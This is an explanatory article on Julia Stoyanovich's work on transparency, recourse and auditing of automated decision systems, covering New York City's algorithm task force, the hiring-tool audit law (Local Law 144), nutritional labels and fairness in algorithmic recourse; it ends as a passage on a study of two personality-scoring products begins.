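# Julia Stoyanovich on transparency, recourse and the regulation of automated decision systems

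## Automated decision systems and two New York laws

Julia Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who studies the fairness and transparency of software that helps make decisions about people. Her field is data management, which covers how people collect, clean, combine and query data, and much of her policy advice draws on it. She earned her doctorate at Columbia University, worked at Drexel University, and now holds posts in computer science and data science at NYU, where she directs the Center for Responsible AI. NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* profiles her public work, which includes an AI literacy programme with the Queens Public Library and two talks at United Nations headquarters in February 2026. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed her to a city task force on algorithms in 2018, and she has testified to the New York City Council about that task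 force and about hiring software.

New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 created the task force to advise on automated decision systems that city agencies use. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias and to tell candidates about the tools.

### What counts as an automated decision system

Stoyanovich (2020), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, gave automated decision systems (ADS) four properties:

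- They process data about people, some of it possibly sensitive or proprietary.
- They help make decisions that matter to people's lives and livelihoods.
- They combine human and automated decision making.
- Their stated goals are to improve efficiency and to promote equitable access to opportunity, or at least not to hinder it.

An ADS always relies heavily on data, but it need not use artificial intelligence or act on its own.

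The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that social service agencies use to decide which homeless people should get help first, fits the definition even though it calculates a risk score without machine learning. The answers are personal data, the score affects who gets services, staff act on it, and its purpose is to direct scarce help sensibly. A wrong score is just as harmful to the person who receives it when it comes from simple arithmetic.

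The fourth property is a little odd because it depends on what designers claim. A tool built purely to cut costs could do the same things to the same people. Local Law 49 has no such condition and covers any computerized algorithm that makes or assists in making decisions. That breadth later caused the task force considerable trouble.

### Transparency of code and of data

Stoyanovich argued that publishing an algorithm's source code, which people seeking transparency often request, helps but is sometimes unnecessary and often insufficient. She made this argument in *Algorithmic and Data Transparency in NYC Agencies*, a talk on the bill that became Local Law 49. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (Abiteboul and Stoyanovich, 2018) called publishing the code a significant step that is "rarely sufficient", even when the code is complete and readable.

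This is because a machine-learning algorithm is generic, and training on a particular data set fits it to a particular job. The same algorithm trained on two different data sets may make different predictions, with different numbers and kinds of mistakes. *Follow the Data! Algorithmic Transparency Starts with Data Transparency* (2018), an essay by Stoyanovich and Bill Howe published by New America, takes predictive policing as its example. If the training data reflect a history of biased policing in poor and mostly African-American neighbourhoods, the predictions will point back to those neighbourhoods, yet someone could read all the code and find nothing wrong with it.

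The same is true of systems that don't make predictions. Nobody can interpret a VI-SPDAT score without knowing how the agency collected the answers. New York's method for matching children to public schools is another example, because its designers used data sets to build and validate it.

Bias can also enter before any algorithm runs. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich imagine a selection program that receives the records of 900 men and 100 women, although women make up half of the population. If the program must pick equal numbers of each, say 50, it selects half of the women and fewer than 6% of the men. But the pool may be lopsided only because the database search was too narrow. If a looser search returns 1,000 men and 500 women, picking 50 of each selects 10% of the women and 5% of the men. Broadening the search is the better fix, but someone who inspected only the final program would miss it.

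Abiteboul and Stoyanovich accept that privacy prevents an agency from posting the records of homeless people or schoolchildren online, so they define data transparency in a way that does not require releasing everything. The operator should release the real data when they can be public. Otherwise, it should publish summaries of the statistical properties that help people interpret the system's decisions, and protect individuals with techniques such as differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to the published figures that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Another substitute is a synthetic data set, made up of artificial records that a program generates to reproduce chosen patterns in the real ones. In the essay with Howe, Stoyanovich also asks agencies to disclose how they gathered and prepared the data, whom they included, and what biases they know of.

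These substitutes have a drawback that gets little attention in the two papers. Somebody has to choose which properties are "relevant" and which patterns the synthetic records should preserve, so an outsider who suspects a bias that the agency never thought to summarize may find no trace of it. Stoyanovich does concede in her slides that transparency is "not a solved problem" and will take time and money.

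Disclosure of this kind is also meant to help the individual. Suppose a system ranks people for a service and gives one of them a score of 42. She can't learn from the number alone why she got it, how she compares with others or what she could do to raise it. To show her how she compares, the agency has to release some information about the other people in the data, even if only a summary.

### The Local Law 49 task force

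The council passed the task force law in 2017, and de Blasio appointed the members in May 2018. There were 17 of them and three chairs, all volunteers. The chairs were city officials. Agencies whose systems might come under review, among them the police, education and children's services departments, had seats alongside academics and civil rights lawyers. As the text in the final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) shows, the law gave them 18 months to make recommendations on six matters:

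- criteria for deciding which agency systems need scrutiny;
- a procedure by which a person affected by a decision can request and receive an explanation;
- a way to determine whether a system disproportionately affects people by race, age, gender, disability, citizenship status or similar categories;
- a way to respond when such a system harms someone;
- public information that lets people assess how each system functions and how the city uses it;
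- the feasibility of archiving systems together with their data.

The law gave them no power to obtain information. It also allowed the city to ignore the recommendations and to withhold information that was proprietary or might interfere with a police investigation.

Eleven months in, two members complained to the council. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) reported that despite numerous requests the city "has not identified even a single system". (Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell University, works on fairness in machine learning.) The day before the hearing, officials had suggested for the first time that two examples might be forthcoming, but they gave no date. The pair warned that a report based on hypothetical examples would stay abstract and be useless in practice.

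The city had cited privacy and security. Stoyanovich and Barocas did not dismiss those concerns, but argued that the task force could not weigh them in the abstract. To decide what should stay secret about a system, it had to know basic facts about that system and the specific reason for secrecy, rather than accept privacy and security as blanket reasons.

They also described "ADS Cards", a form the task force had been developing to collect specific details about a system from its developers and operators. The cards drew on research into standard disclosures, including a "nutritional label" for rankings that Stoyanovich had helped design. The two witnesses considered the cards promising, but at the start of 2019 the city had the task force abandon them, for reasons that they said "remain unclear".

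They asked the council to press the city for information and examples and, if the city refused, to amend the law so that members had legal authority to demand them. They also asked it to extend the deadline if collecting the information took longer, and to supervise the task force more actively. Otherwise, they feared, the first such effort in the United States would be a missed opportunity.

The city eventually produced examples. After working out a procedure for legal review, the task force looked at four systems, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. But PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) pointed out that the final report, published in November 2019, does not explain what the four systems were, how the members reviewed them or what they learned. This is close to the outcome predicted in the April testimony.

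The law's definition of an ADS was partly blamed for this. The task force wrote that Local Law 49 arguably covered internet searches and spreadsheets, so an employee who added up a column might be using an ADS. Some members wanted to narrow the definition, while others feared that doing so would exclude important tools. Meredith Whittaker, a member and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research group at NYU, disputed that breadth was the obstacle. Whittaker said, as quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, that non-governmental members had repeatedly argued for a broad definition, under which whether a spreadsheet counted would depend on the purpose and context of its use.

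Whittaker had the stronger argument. As MuckRock noted, a spreadsheet formula that weights the factors in a benefits application can change someone's life, whereas one that totals an office budget normally does not. The law already made roughly this distinction, because its definition of an *agency* ADS covered only tools for decisions "that impact the public". The broad definition also did not stop AI Now from publishing its own list of reported city systems in April 2019, the month of the testimony. In the end, the task force kept the broad definition and proposed that agencies prioritize their tools by factors such as complexity, the personal data used and potential harm.

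The rest of the report is similarly cautious. It recommends a central body to guide agencies, public education, a single online contact point for questions about decisions, and internal assessments that check at least for differences between groups in outcomes and errors. The members could not agree on giving the central body enforcement powers, so the report does not recommend them. It also notes that consensus sometimes required more general wording.

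### The city's response, and what came after

De Blasio responded on 19 November 2019 with *Executive Order No. 50*, which created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. The officer was to write policies for agencies, set up a way to handle complaints of harm, run a public education effort and report on progress every two years from December 2020. A committee of city officials and another made up mostly of outside experts would advise. The order required agencies to cooperate but set no penalty for those that did not.

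Members disagreed sharply about what the task force had achieved. Whittaker told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". Rashida Richardson of AI Now, who edited the critical shadow report *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), dismissed the new post as an effort to look busy. She argued in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) that the city should use its purchasing power and contract only with firms willing to disclose how their technology works. The mayor's office replied to critics that 19 of the 20 members and chairs had reached consensus.

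Stoyanovich was milder than in April. In the mayor's announcement, *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2019), she called the order "a necessary step" towards making the recommendations concrete, and asked for evidence of a strong commitment to public education. Harsh criticism would be unexpected in a mayor's press release, but she told PoliticsNY much the same. She said the city could have done more from the beginning to give members access to its systems, but she called the report "significant progress" and said the group's role had been to advise, not to change policy immediately.

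A year later Stoyanovich was less patient. In the November 2020 testimony she told the council that "we have not yet seen the City act" on the task force's recommendations about informing the public. In a later comment in NYU Tandon's *Why it's so hard to regulate algorithms*, she repeated her April 2019 complaint and extended it to companies: "We don’t actually know where government entities or businesses use these systems".

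The council has since tried to close that gap through legislation. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use, though the council itself has found compliance inconsistent, according to Government Technology. In November 2025 it unanimously passed a package of bills called the GUARD Act, which City & State (2025) counted as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own algorithms. According to the New York City Council (2025), the package creates an independent office to audit and monitor agency tools and investigate complaints from the public, sets citywide standards for fairness testing and privacy, and requires the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed before deployment. As written, the package supplies much of what Stoyanovich and Barocas wanted in 2019, including the authority that the task force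 lacked, but the city has been slower to put such measures into practice. In August 2026, McDonough (2026) reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* that the state comptroller had found the city had only partially carried out recommendations from 2023 on its use of AI.

### Local Law 144

The hiring law began as a bill, Int 1894-2020, on the sale of automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). Stoyanovich testified in strong support on 12 November 2020 but warned that audits and disclosures could turn into "a rubber stamp". On 10 November 2021 the council passed an amended version that put the duties on employers and employment agencies instead of sellers. It became law that December without the mayor's signature. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the nation.

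The law defines an AEDT as a computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The process must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which writes and enforces the rules, narrowed this definition. Under its final rules, a tool counts only if a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights, and the employer relies on the output alone, weights it above every other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. A formula whose weights a manager set by hand can therefore be an ADS in Stoyanovich's sense but fall outside Local Law 144.

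For tools that qualify, the law imposes these duties:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Audit | An independent auditor must have tested the tool for disparate impact by sex and by race or ethnicity within the year before its use. |
| Publication | The employer must post a summary of the latest audit, with the date it began using the tool, on its website. |
| Notice | City residents must learn at least ten business days ahead that the employer will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. |
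| Data | The employer must disclose the type and source of the data and its retention policy, either online or within 30 days of a written request. |
| Penalties | Up to $500 for a first violation, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, as does each missed notice. |

The law is weaker than early summaries suggested. It sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a poor audit has met the audit requirement, although other discrimination laws still apply. Candidates may ask for an alternative process, but DCWP's rules do not oblige the employer to provide one. NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich comments on NYC bill to rein in AI hiring tools* had described a ban on tools unless a yearly audit could show that they would not discriminate, and an option for candidates to choose another process, such as human review.

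The law took effect on 1 January 2023. DCWP twice postponed enforcement while it worked on the rules, adopted the final rules in April 2023 and began enforcing the law on 5 July. Hoodline (2026) reported in May on a council bill, introduced after a state audit had criticized DCWP's work, that would create an office to take complaints online and recommend enforcement action. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees.

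## What people should be told, and how they can respond

In Abiteboul and Stoyanovich's example, the person with the unexplained score of 42 at least knows that a system scored her, which many people never learn. Someone in her position may want four things, and getting one doesn't guarantee the others: notice that a system is in use, an explanation of its result, a chance to correct or contest that result, and a way to change the outcome by changing something about herself.

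Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, described such a case at a January 2026 hearing, summarized in the New York State Senate's *Hearing Report* (2026). A hospital patient in serious pain lost her opioid prescription after NarxCare, a system that estimates a patient's risk of misusing controlled drugs, flagged her. Her doctor then dropped her as a patient. It later emerged that the system had confused her record with that of her dog, whose medicines someone had entered under her name. Nobody had told her about the system, so she couldn't ask what it had found, and without an explanation she couldn't point out the mistake. Advice on lowering her risk score would have been useless, because she needed someone to correct the record. Such advice could help someone whose score was accurate but unfavorable.

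Research on fairness in organizations has long treated correction as a separate requirement. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) uses a 1980 scheme that lists correctability alongside consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness and the suppression of bias.

### The nutritional label

Stoyanovich proposes to address much of this with a short, standard disclosure modelled on food labels. The idea began with rankings. In 2016 she and Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argued that people often can't interpret a ranking even when they have the formula. Someone who knows how a ranker computed her score of 10.5 still doesn't know whether that is high or low, because her rank depends on everyone else's score.

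The published weights can mislead her too. Suppose a formula for ranking university departments gives a weight of 0.9 to average test scores, which range only from 158 to 160, and 0.1 to faculty size, which ranges from 10 to 110. Two departments' totals can then differ by at most 1.8 points because of test scores, but by up to 10 because of size. Size therefore mostly determines the ranking, although its weight is one ninth as large.

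*A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) presents Ranking Facts, a web tool that generates labels to expose such effects. A "Recipe" panel gives the formula and its weights, and an "Ingredients" panel lists the attributes that most affected the result. Other panels report whether small changes would reorder the list, whether it treats groups equally by several statistical tests, and how varied the top ten are. When the team ranked computer science departments, test scores appeared in the Recipe but made little difference, and every department in the top ten was large. The fairness panel could handle only attributes with two values, such as large and small, so it could not yet compare more than two ethnic groups.

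The label also shifts work onto the vendor. Outsiders can audit or reverse-engineer a system, but that is expensive, and they need to know what to look for. Stoyanovich and Goodman compare this to making shoppers test their own food because manufacturers won't list the ingredients. *Nutritional Labels for Data and Models*, a 2019 paper by Stoyanovich and Howe, proposes generating labels at least partly automatically, as part of the process that produces the data or model.

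Stoyanovich and Howe, in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, had already set out in 2018 what separates a label from ordinary documentation. Three of their requirements reappear in Stoyanovich's later advice on hiring:

- **Comprehensible:** the label is short, simple and clear, and does not try to record every processing step.
- **Consultative:** it gives people information they can act on.
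- **Comparable:** it lets people compare related products, which implies a common standard.

They also wanted labels to be concrete enough to help people decide whether to use the data. Their example of consultative information is a consumer who cancels unused credit cards to raise their credit score. Advice has to be correct as well as actionable, and this example is shaky because closing a card reduces the person's available credit, which can lower the score.

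The early labels were for people who use rankings, such as a student choosing a department. A job applicant can't pick a different screening tool for the job she wants, so she has to use the label to decide whether to apply, what to ask for and what to dispute.

### One applicant, two labels

In *Hiring and AI*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article, Stoyanovich proposed giving applicants one label before they apply and another if the employer rejects them. She described both labels in more detail in her June 2022 testimony to DCWP.

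Suppose an applicant named Ruth sees an advertisement for a payroll job. The posting label summarizes how the employer will screen her, including the qualifications or characteristics that the screening tool looks for. Stoyanovich also wants employers to disclose why those characteristics are relevant to the job. If the label mentions a timed video interview and Ruth has a speech impairment, she can ask for an accommodation before the tool scores her. She could also opt out of the interview or decide not to apply.

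Opting out may put an applicant at a disadvantage. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* raises the question of what applicants reveal by choosing a human interviewer over an AI one. If employers read anything into that choice, opting out could hurt Ruth's chances, and a label can't prevent that.

Suppose she applies and the employer turns her down. The decision label shows how her qualifications measured up to the requirements, how she compared with other applicants, and how the system extracted the information about her. The last item is what makes correction possible. If the label shows that the tool found no bookkeeping certificate in her CV, and she has one, she can dispute the result. If she lacks the certificate, she knows what to get before she applies again.

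The comparison with other applicants is harder to provide because it could compromise their privacy, the same problem that limits data transparency generally. In a pool of four, even an average could reveal a lot about the other three.

Local Law 144's notice clause covers part of the posting label, but nothing in the law corresponds to the decision label. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich*, given in January 2023, Stoyanovich (2023) complained that DCWP's rule making had dealt almost entirely with bias audits, which she did not consider the most important part of the law. She argued that without specific information about what a tool screens for, its decisions "will remain uncontestable by job seekers". She asked DCWP to require disclosures that job seekers could understand and act on, and to involve job seekers in designing and testing the labels.

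She thinks labels could also help employers, who often don't know what data their screening tools use. A label could show managers which factors a tool uses and let them decide whether to change those factors. In the 2021 article, she accepts that AI can match applicants to clear requirements but says it cannot exercise discretion or subjective judgment.

### Labels for recruiters and for machines

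A label that suits Ruth won't necessarily suit the recruiter who reads her application. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) proposed in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* that transparency be designed around the people who need it. Sloane, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, including Stoyanovich (2023), went further in *Introducing contextual transparency for automated decision systems*, arguing that perfect transparency for everyone is impossible. "Contextual transparency" means fitting the disclosure to a particular profession, system and purpose.

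NYU Tandon's *Better transparency* divides the method into three parts. Designers interview or survey the system's users to learn what those users need to know. The designers also study the system's inputs, outputs and technical limits. Then they work out how knowing more about the process would help with a specific goal, such as a more diverse pool of candidates.

The team tried this on LinkedIn Recruiter, which ranks candidates in response to searches that recruiters build with AND, OR and NOT. Recruiters checked the results rather than trusting the rankings blindly, and often changed their keywords. They told the researchers that the lack of transparency made it harder to recruit for diversity. One part of the proposed label is fixed and explains how the system works in general. The other part changes with each search, so that a recruiter can see whether the results match what she meant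 to ask for. The label could help Ruth indirectly, if a recruiter notices that a badly worded search has excluded her, but Ruth would never see it.

Stoyanovich's most recent proposal is for labels that software can read. Speaking to officials from national statistical agencies at the United Nations in February 2026, she gave the example of someone who asks an AI system about a country's economic growth. The answer may mix old and revised figures and leave out the margin of error and who produced the numbers. NYU Tandon reports that her labels would state where official figures come from, which release they belong to, how uncertain they are and the conditions for using them. NYU Tandon's *AI Readiness for Official Data and Statistics* describes a keynote to the UN Statistical Commission in which she urged governments to treat such descriptions as a changing part of the data, not just as documentation.

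Stoyanovich and Howe had already asked for much of this in their 2018 post. They wanted labels that computers can read, that people can combine when they merge data sets, and that stay with the data. Combining labels is not always simple, because a group may have enough records in each of two data sets but too few among the records that match when the two are joined.

### Recourse when the bar moves

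Suppose the decision label shows Ruth that she scored 60 and the cut-off was 70. She retrains and gains 5 points every three months, so she expects to qualify in six months. But other rejected applicants are also improving, new ones keep arriving, and the cut-off rises by 2 points every three months.

| Quarters since rejection | Ruth's score | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | Rejected |
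| 1 | 65 | 72 | Rejected |
| 2 | 70 | 74 | Rejected |
| 3 | 75 | 76 | Rejected |
| 4 | 80 | 78 | Hired |

After two quarters Ruth has followed the label's instructions exactly, and the employer still rejects her. She needs a full year and a gain of 20 points to get in. Another applicant who starts at 68 and improves at the same pace gets in after one quarter with a gain of 5 points. Because Ruth started 8 points lower, she needs four times the effort and waits nine months longer. In general, an applicant who starts *g* points below the cut-off and gains *r* points a round, while the cut-off rises by *d* points a round, gets in after *g*/(*r* − *d*) rounds, rounded up, or never if *r* is no greater than *d*.

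In *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024), Bell, Fonseca, Stoyanovich and colleagues turned these two quantities into measures of fairness between groups. Effort-to-recourse is the average total improvement made by people who first failed, acted on the advice and later succeeded. The researchers divide the disadvantaged group's average by the advantaged group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal effort, and they treat a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2 as unfair. Time-to-recourse is the average number of rounds those people needed, and the groups are compared by subtracting one average from the other. In the example above, the effort ratio is 4 and the time gap is 3 rounds.

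They tested the measures in a simulation with 1,000 artificial applicants. Each of the 20 rounds had 100 places and 100 newcomers, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. Each applicant's score was the plain average of two features. Rejected applicants were told which change would have met the current cut-off with the least effort, and successful ones left. Both groups had equally strong top performers, but the weaker members of the disadvantaged group started up to three standard deviations lower.

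Because the top performers in both groups were alike, the groups won places at nearly equal rates, and the system would have passed a standard fairness test. But rejected members of the disadvantaged group were much further from the cut-off than those of the other group. When both groups tried equally hard, the effort ratio rose from 1.00 with no starting gap to 1.21, 1.43 and 1.64 as the gap widened.

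The remedy that Bell and colleagues propose, circumstance-normalized selection, gives each group places in proportion to its size and fills them with that group's highest scorers. The idea comes from a school of thought about equal opportunity that treats people's starting circumstances as luck. On this view, applicants should compete only against others who started in similar circumstances, so that differences among them reflect effort. The authors also tried an existing method, counterfactual data augmentation, which retrains the scoring model on extra records that show rejected people as they would look after following the advice. With the largest starting gap, the results were:

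| Who tries harder | Effort ratio: no remedy | Effort ratio: selection within groups | Effort ratio: both methods | Time gap: no remedy | Time gap: selection within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 1.64 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Advantaged group, twice as hard | 1.43 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 2.53 | −0.03 |
| Disadvantaged group, twice as hard | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.18 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

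Selection within groups nearly eliminates the time gap in every case. It also reduces the effort ratio, except when the disadvantaged group tries harder. In that case, the paper's figures show the ratio getting slightly worse, although its text describes an improvement. With no starting gap, the ratio rises from 1.06 to 1.37, probably because hard-working people now compete mainly against one another, so each place takes more effort to win. Retraining alone reduced the effort ratio, but when effort was equal it lengthened the time gap from 1.57 rounds to 2.48. The authors suspect that retraining increases competition by bringing the cut-off within reach of more people. They recommend using both methods unless time is the only concern.

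The most discouraging result is in the bottom row. With no remedy in place, disadvantaged applicants who tried twice as hard succeeded only about a sixth of a round sooner than the others. Knowing how to improve and working at it was not enough to make up for where they started.

There are reasons to be cautious about the remedy. It uses only scores within groups and does not measure effort directly. In the simulation, "effort" means points gained, so an hour of study after a night shift counts only for the points it adds. The paper leaves open how much an institution would lose by passing over higher scorers. The remedy also faces a legal barrier in US hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. The paper suggests an alternative that would not require sorting applicants by group, which is to judge returning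 applicants on how much they have improved.

The team also tested another published remedy, which moves the decision boundary so that rejected people in each group are equally far from it. In one experiment, the boundary shifted gradually until it reversed, and applicants had to make their records worse to succeed.

Changing conditions, like competition, can spoil advice. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) kept the decision model fixed and let conditions change, through inflation for example. A person who is told she needs a degree may spend years earning it, and the degree may no longer be enough because her other circumstances have changed. They proved that unless the world is stationary, advice can fail over time even when its designers built in a margin for uncertainty. In their simulations, it failed more often when the trend over time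 was stronger. Their method does better, but it needs a usable estimate of how conditions will change.

Advice on a decision label should therefore at least be dated. An employer could also promise to honour the old cut-off for a year, which would shift the risk from Ruth to the company that gave her the advice.

All of this rests on little evidence about real people. Bell and colleagues know of no public data set on real recourse, and they note that even the standard example, a bank that tells a rejected borrower exactly what to change, does not seem to exist outside the literature. The closest thing to it is the reason codes that US lenders give. Code 24, for example, means that an applicant has too many bank cards with high balances relative to their limits, but it doesn't specify how many is too many.

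### Objections

Companies often say that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The New York State Senate reports that at the 2026 hearing on a proposed New York AI Act, the trade group BSA raised this objection to auditors' access, and another trade group, TechNet, raised it about reporting duties. A label is less intrusive than an audit because a vendor can list the factors that matter most without releasing its code. But Stoyanovich and Goodman also suggested a widget that lets people change their inputs and see how the result changes. If the formula is simple, a competitor could work out every weight by changing one input at a time. The trade-secret objection is fair when applied to the widget, but not when applied to telling Ruth that the tool looked for a certificate.

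The objection that applicants will game the criteria they are told about is stronger for some criteria than for others. If applicants earn a bookkeeping certificate because they learn that a tool rewards it, the employer gets better bookkeepers, but if they learn that the tool rewards certain words, they will just add the words. Secrecy is a weak defence against gaming in any case. Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the job site Freelancer.com to study how language models disrupt the value of written applications as a signal to employers. Applicants can now tailor a letter in seconds without seeing any label, so keeping a preference for tailored letters secret already does little to prevent gaming.

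Some explanations don't help people get a better result. Data Responsibly's *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems* gives the example of a loan applicant who learns from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, that her age counted most against her. Another applicant might learn that she needs ten times her income. Neither can do much about it. Such explanations can still be useful as evidence. A rejected job applicant who learns that her age was the main factor may have grounds for a discrimination claim, so designers shouldn't leave a factor off the label just because she can't change it.

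The bill would require notice five days before a decision. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, which represents 550 technology companies, made the complaint about "notice fatigue". According to the New York State Senate's summary of his written testimony, he predicted that notices for every AI interaction would tire consumers without benefiting them. He added that human review of every appeal would be too expensive for small businesses. Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management objected that advance notice, opt-outs and appeals would disrupt hiring and make job seekers lose opportunities. Stoyanovich testified in support of the bill at the same hearing.

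Fatigue is a serious worry for routine interactions. It is less of a worry after a rejected job application or a cancelled prescription, because the person already wants to know what happened. But someone who applies for 80 jobs would face 80 posting labels, and would probably stop reading them unless they were short and all used the same layout. Data Responsibly itself warns, under the heading "Less May be More", against the instinct to disclose as much as possible.

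Tests with users could settle much of this, but the case for the labels doesn't yet include any tests with job seekers. Stoyanovich asked DCWP to have job seekers help test the labels but reported no results from such a test. Yang and colleagues demonstrated Ranking Facts on three data sets but did not test whether people understood it. *Null Compliance* (2024) used 155 students as model job seekers, but it examined employers' compliance with Local Law 144 rather than the labels.

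The closest evidence comes from actual food labels. Wimer and Szymanski (2025) found that people were significantly better at assessing nutrient amounts and interpreting numbers when the labels were interactive. But understanding a food label is much easier than disputing a rejection, and nobody in that study was trying to change a decision. For the recruiter label, NYU Tandon reports that the researchers suggested interviews, work diaries and A/B tests, which give different versions to different people at random. An employer could A/B test decision labels by giving them to a random half of its rejected applicants and counting how many in each half report an error, appeal, or return later and get the job.

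## What audits should test

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face produces different outcomes for protected groups. A minimum height for warehouse staff, for example, does not mention sex but excludes more women than men. The bias audit required by Local Law 144 tests only for this kind of difference.

Under DCWP's rules, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool advances, by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 36 of 120 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 1.0 for men and 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for women. The auditor does the same for categories of race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

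US regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines. Under it, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination that deserves a closer look. The women's ratio of 0.75 would be below that threshold, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio.

Many tools give scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is then 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 4% / 16% = 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of audits published by employers and vendors, criticizes the metrics for not matching how employers use the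 tools.

### The coin flip

A tool that ignores the applications and flips a coin for each one will advance about half of every group, so its impact ratios will tend towards 1.0. They can be lower by chance in small samples. With 100 men and 100 women, a fair coin produces a ratio below 0.8 about 12% of the time, but with 1,000 of each it almost never does. An employer that used such a tool on a large pool could publish excellent bias audit results even though it chose whom to interview at random.

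Stoyanovich told the City Council in November 2020, a year before the law passed, that an audit should establish whether a tool finds promising candidates "better than a random coin flip". She compared hiring software to food, medicine and bridges, which people expect both to work and to be safe. She was especially scathing about tools that claim to predict job performance from body language and speech in a video interview, calling them "at best an elaborate random number generator".

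The rules let auditors use test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found that some of the audits that followed used applicant scores from a standard Python function that picks numbers at random. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Audits based on such data don't show how the tool treats applicants.

### What Stoyanovich asked for

Between 2020 and 2023, Stoyanovich made much the same recommendations to the council and then to DCWP. She wanted auditors to test whether a tool works, disclose their criteria and methods, and say whether they had tested it on people similar to the New Yorkers it would screen. A tool that performs well on recent graduates in one state may do badly on mid-career nurses in Queens. Here she applies her argument for data transparency to audits.

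She also wanted audits to explain why each feature that a tool uses is relevant to the job. Some of the statistical patterns that a model picks up are accidental. If a firm's best salespeople happen to have rowed at college, a model trained on their records may score rowers higher. Listing rowing among the factors would be honest but wouldn't justify using it. Even a reasonable feature can mean different things for different groups. Stoyanovich's example is the SAT mathematics test, on which average scores and the spread of scores differ by race. Researchers often trace these differences to inequalities early in life.

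Stoyanovich also objected that the audits leave out some groups. In 2021 she wrote a New York Times article on hiring technology with Alexandra Reeve Givens and Hilke Schellmann. The most prominent theme in the readers' comments was age discrimination, which the law's audits don't cover. In January 2023 she told DCWP that it had given no attention to disability in its rulemaking and that the audits also neglected intersecting groups.

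An audit that tests for disparities by sex and by race separately can miss disparities between combinations of the two. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply, and the tool advances 20, 40, 40 and 20 of them. It advances 60 women and 60 men, and 60 Black and 60 white applicants, so the ratios for sex and for race are both 1.0. But Black women advance at half the rate of Black men. The final rules, which DCWP adopted that April, require ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, but not for age or disability.

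Disability would be difficult to add to these audits. Stoyanovich cited reports from 2014 that online personality tests disproportionately rejected people with depression or bipolar disorder who had the right skills. She acknowledged that such discrimination is very hard to detect because many applicants don't disclose a disability. Without that information, an auditor can't calculate selection rates for disabled applicants.

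Finally, she asked for one set of public criteria for all audits, so that employers could compare tools before buying them and the public could debate what the tests should measure.

Effectiveness is the most important item on Stoyanovich's list and the hardest to test. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so a tool that rejects excellent candidates leaves no record of the mistake. Checking properly might mean hiring some of the people with low scores, which few employers would agree to. Stoyanovich poses the coin-flip question in her testimony but doesn't say how an auditor should get around this problem. It is easier to test whether the tool gives the same person the same answer twice.

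### Humantic AI and Crystal

From November 2020 to September 2021, a New York University team ran that test on two products, Humantic AI and Crystal. Stoyanovich worked on it with data scientists, a sociologist, an industrial psychologist and Schellmann, an investigative journalist. Both products generate personality scores from a CV or LinkedIn profile, and employers can use the scores to rank candidates. Both use DiSC, a scheme with four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. The company behind DiSC advises against using it to screen job applicants.

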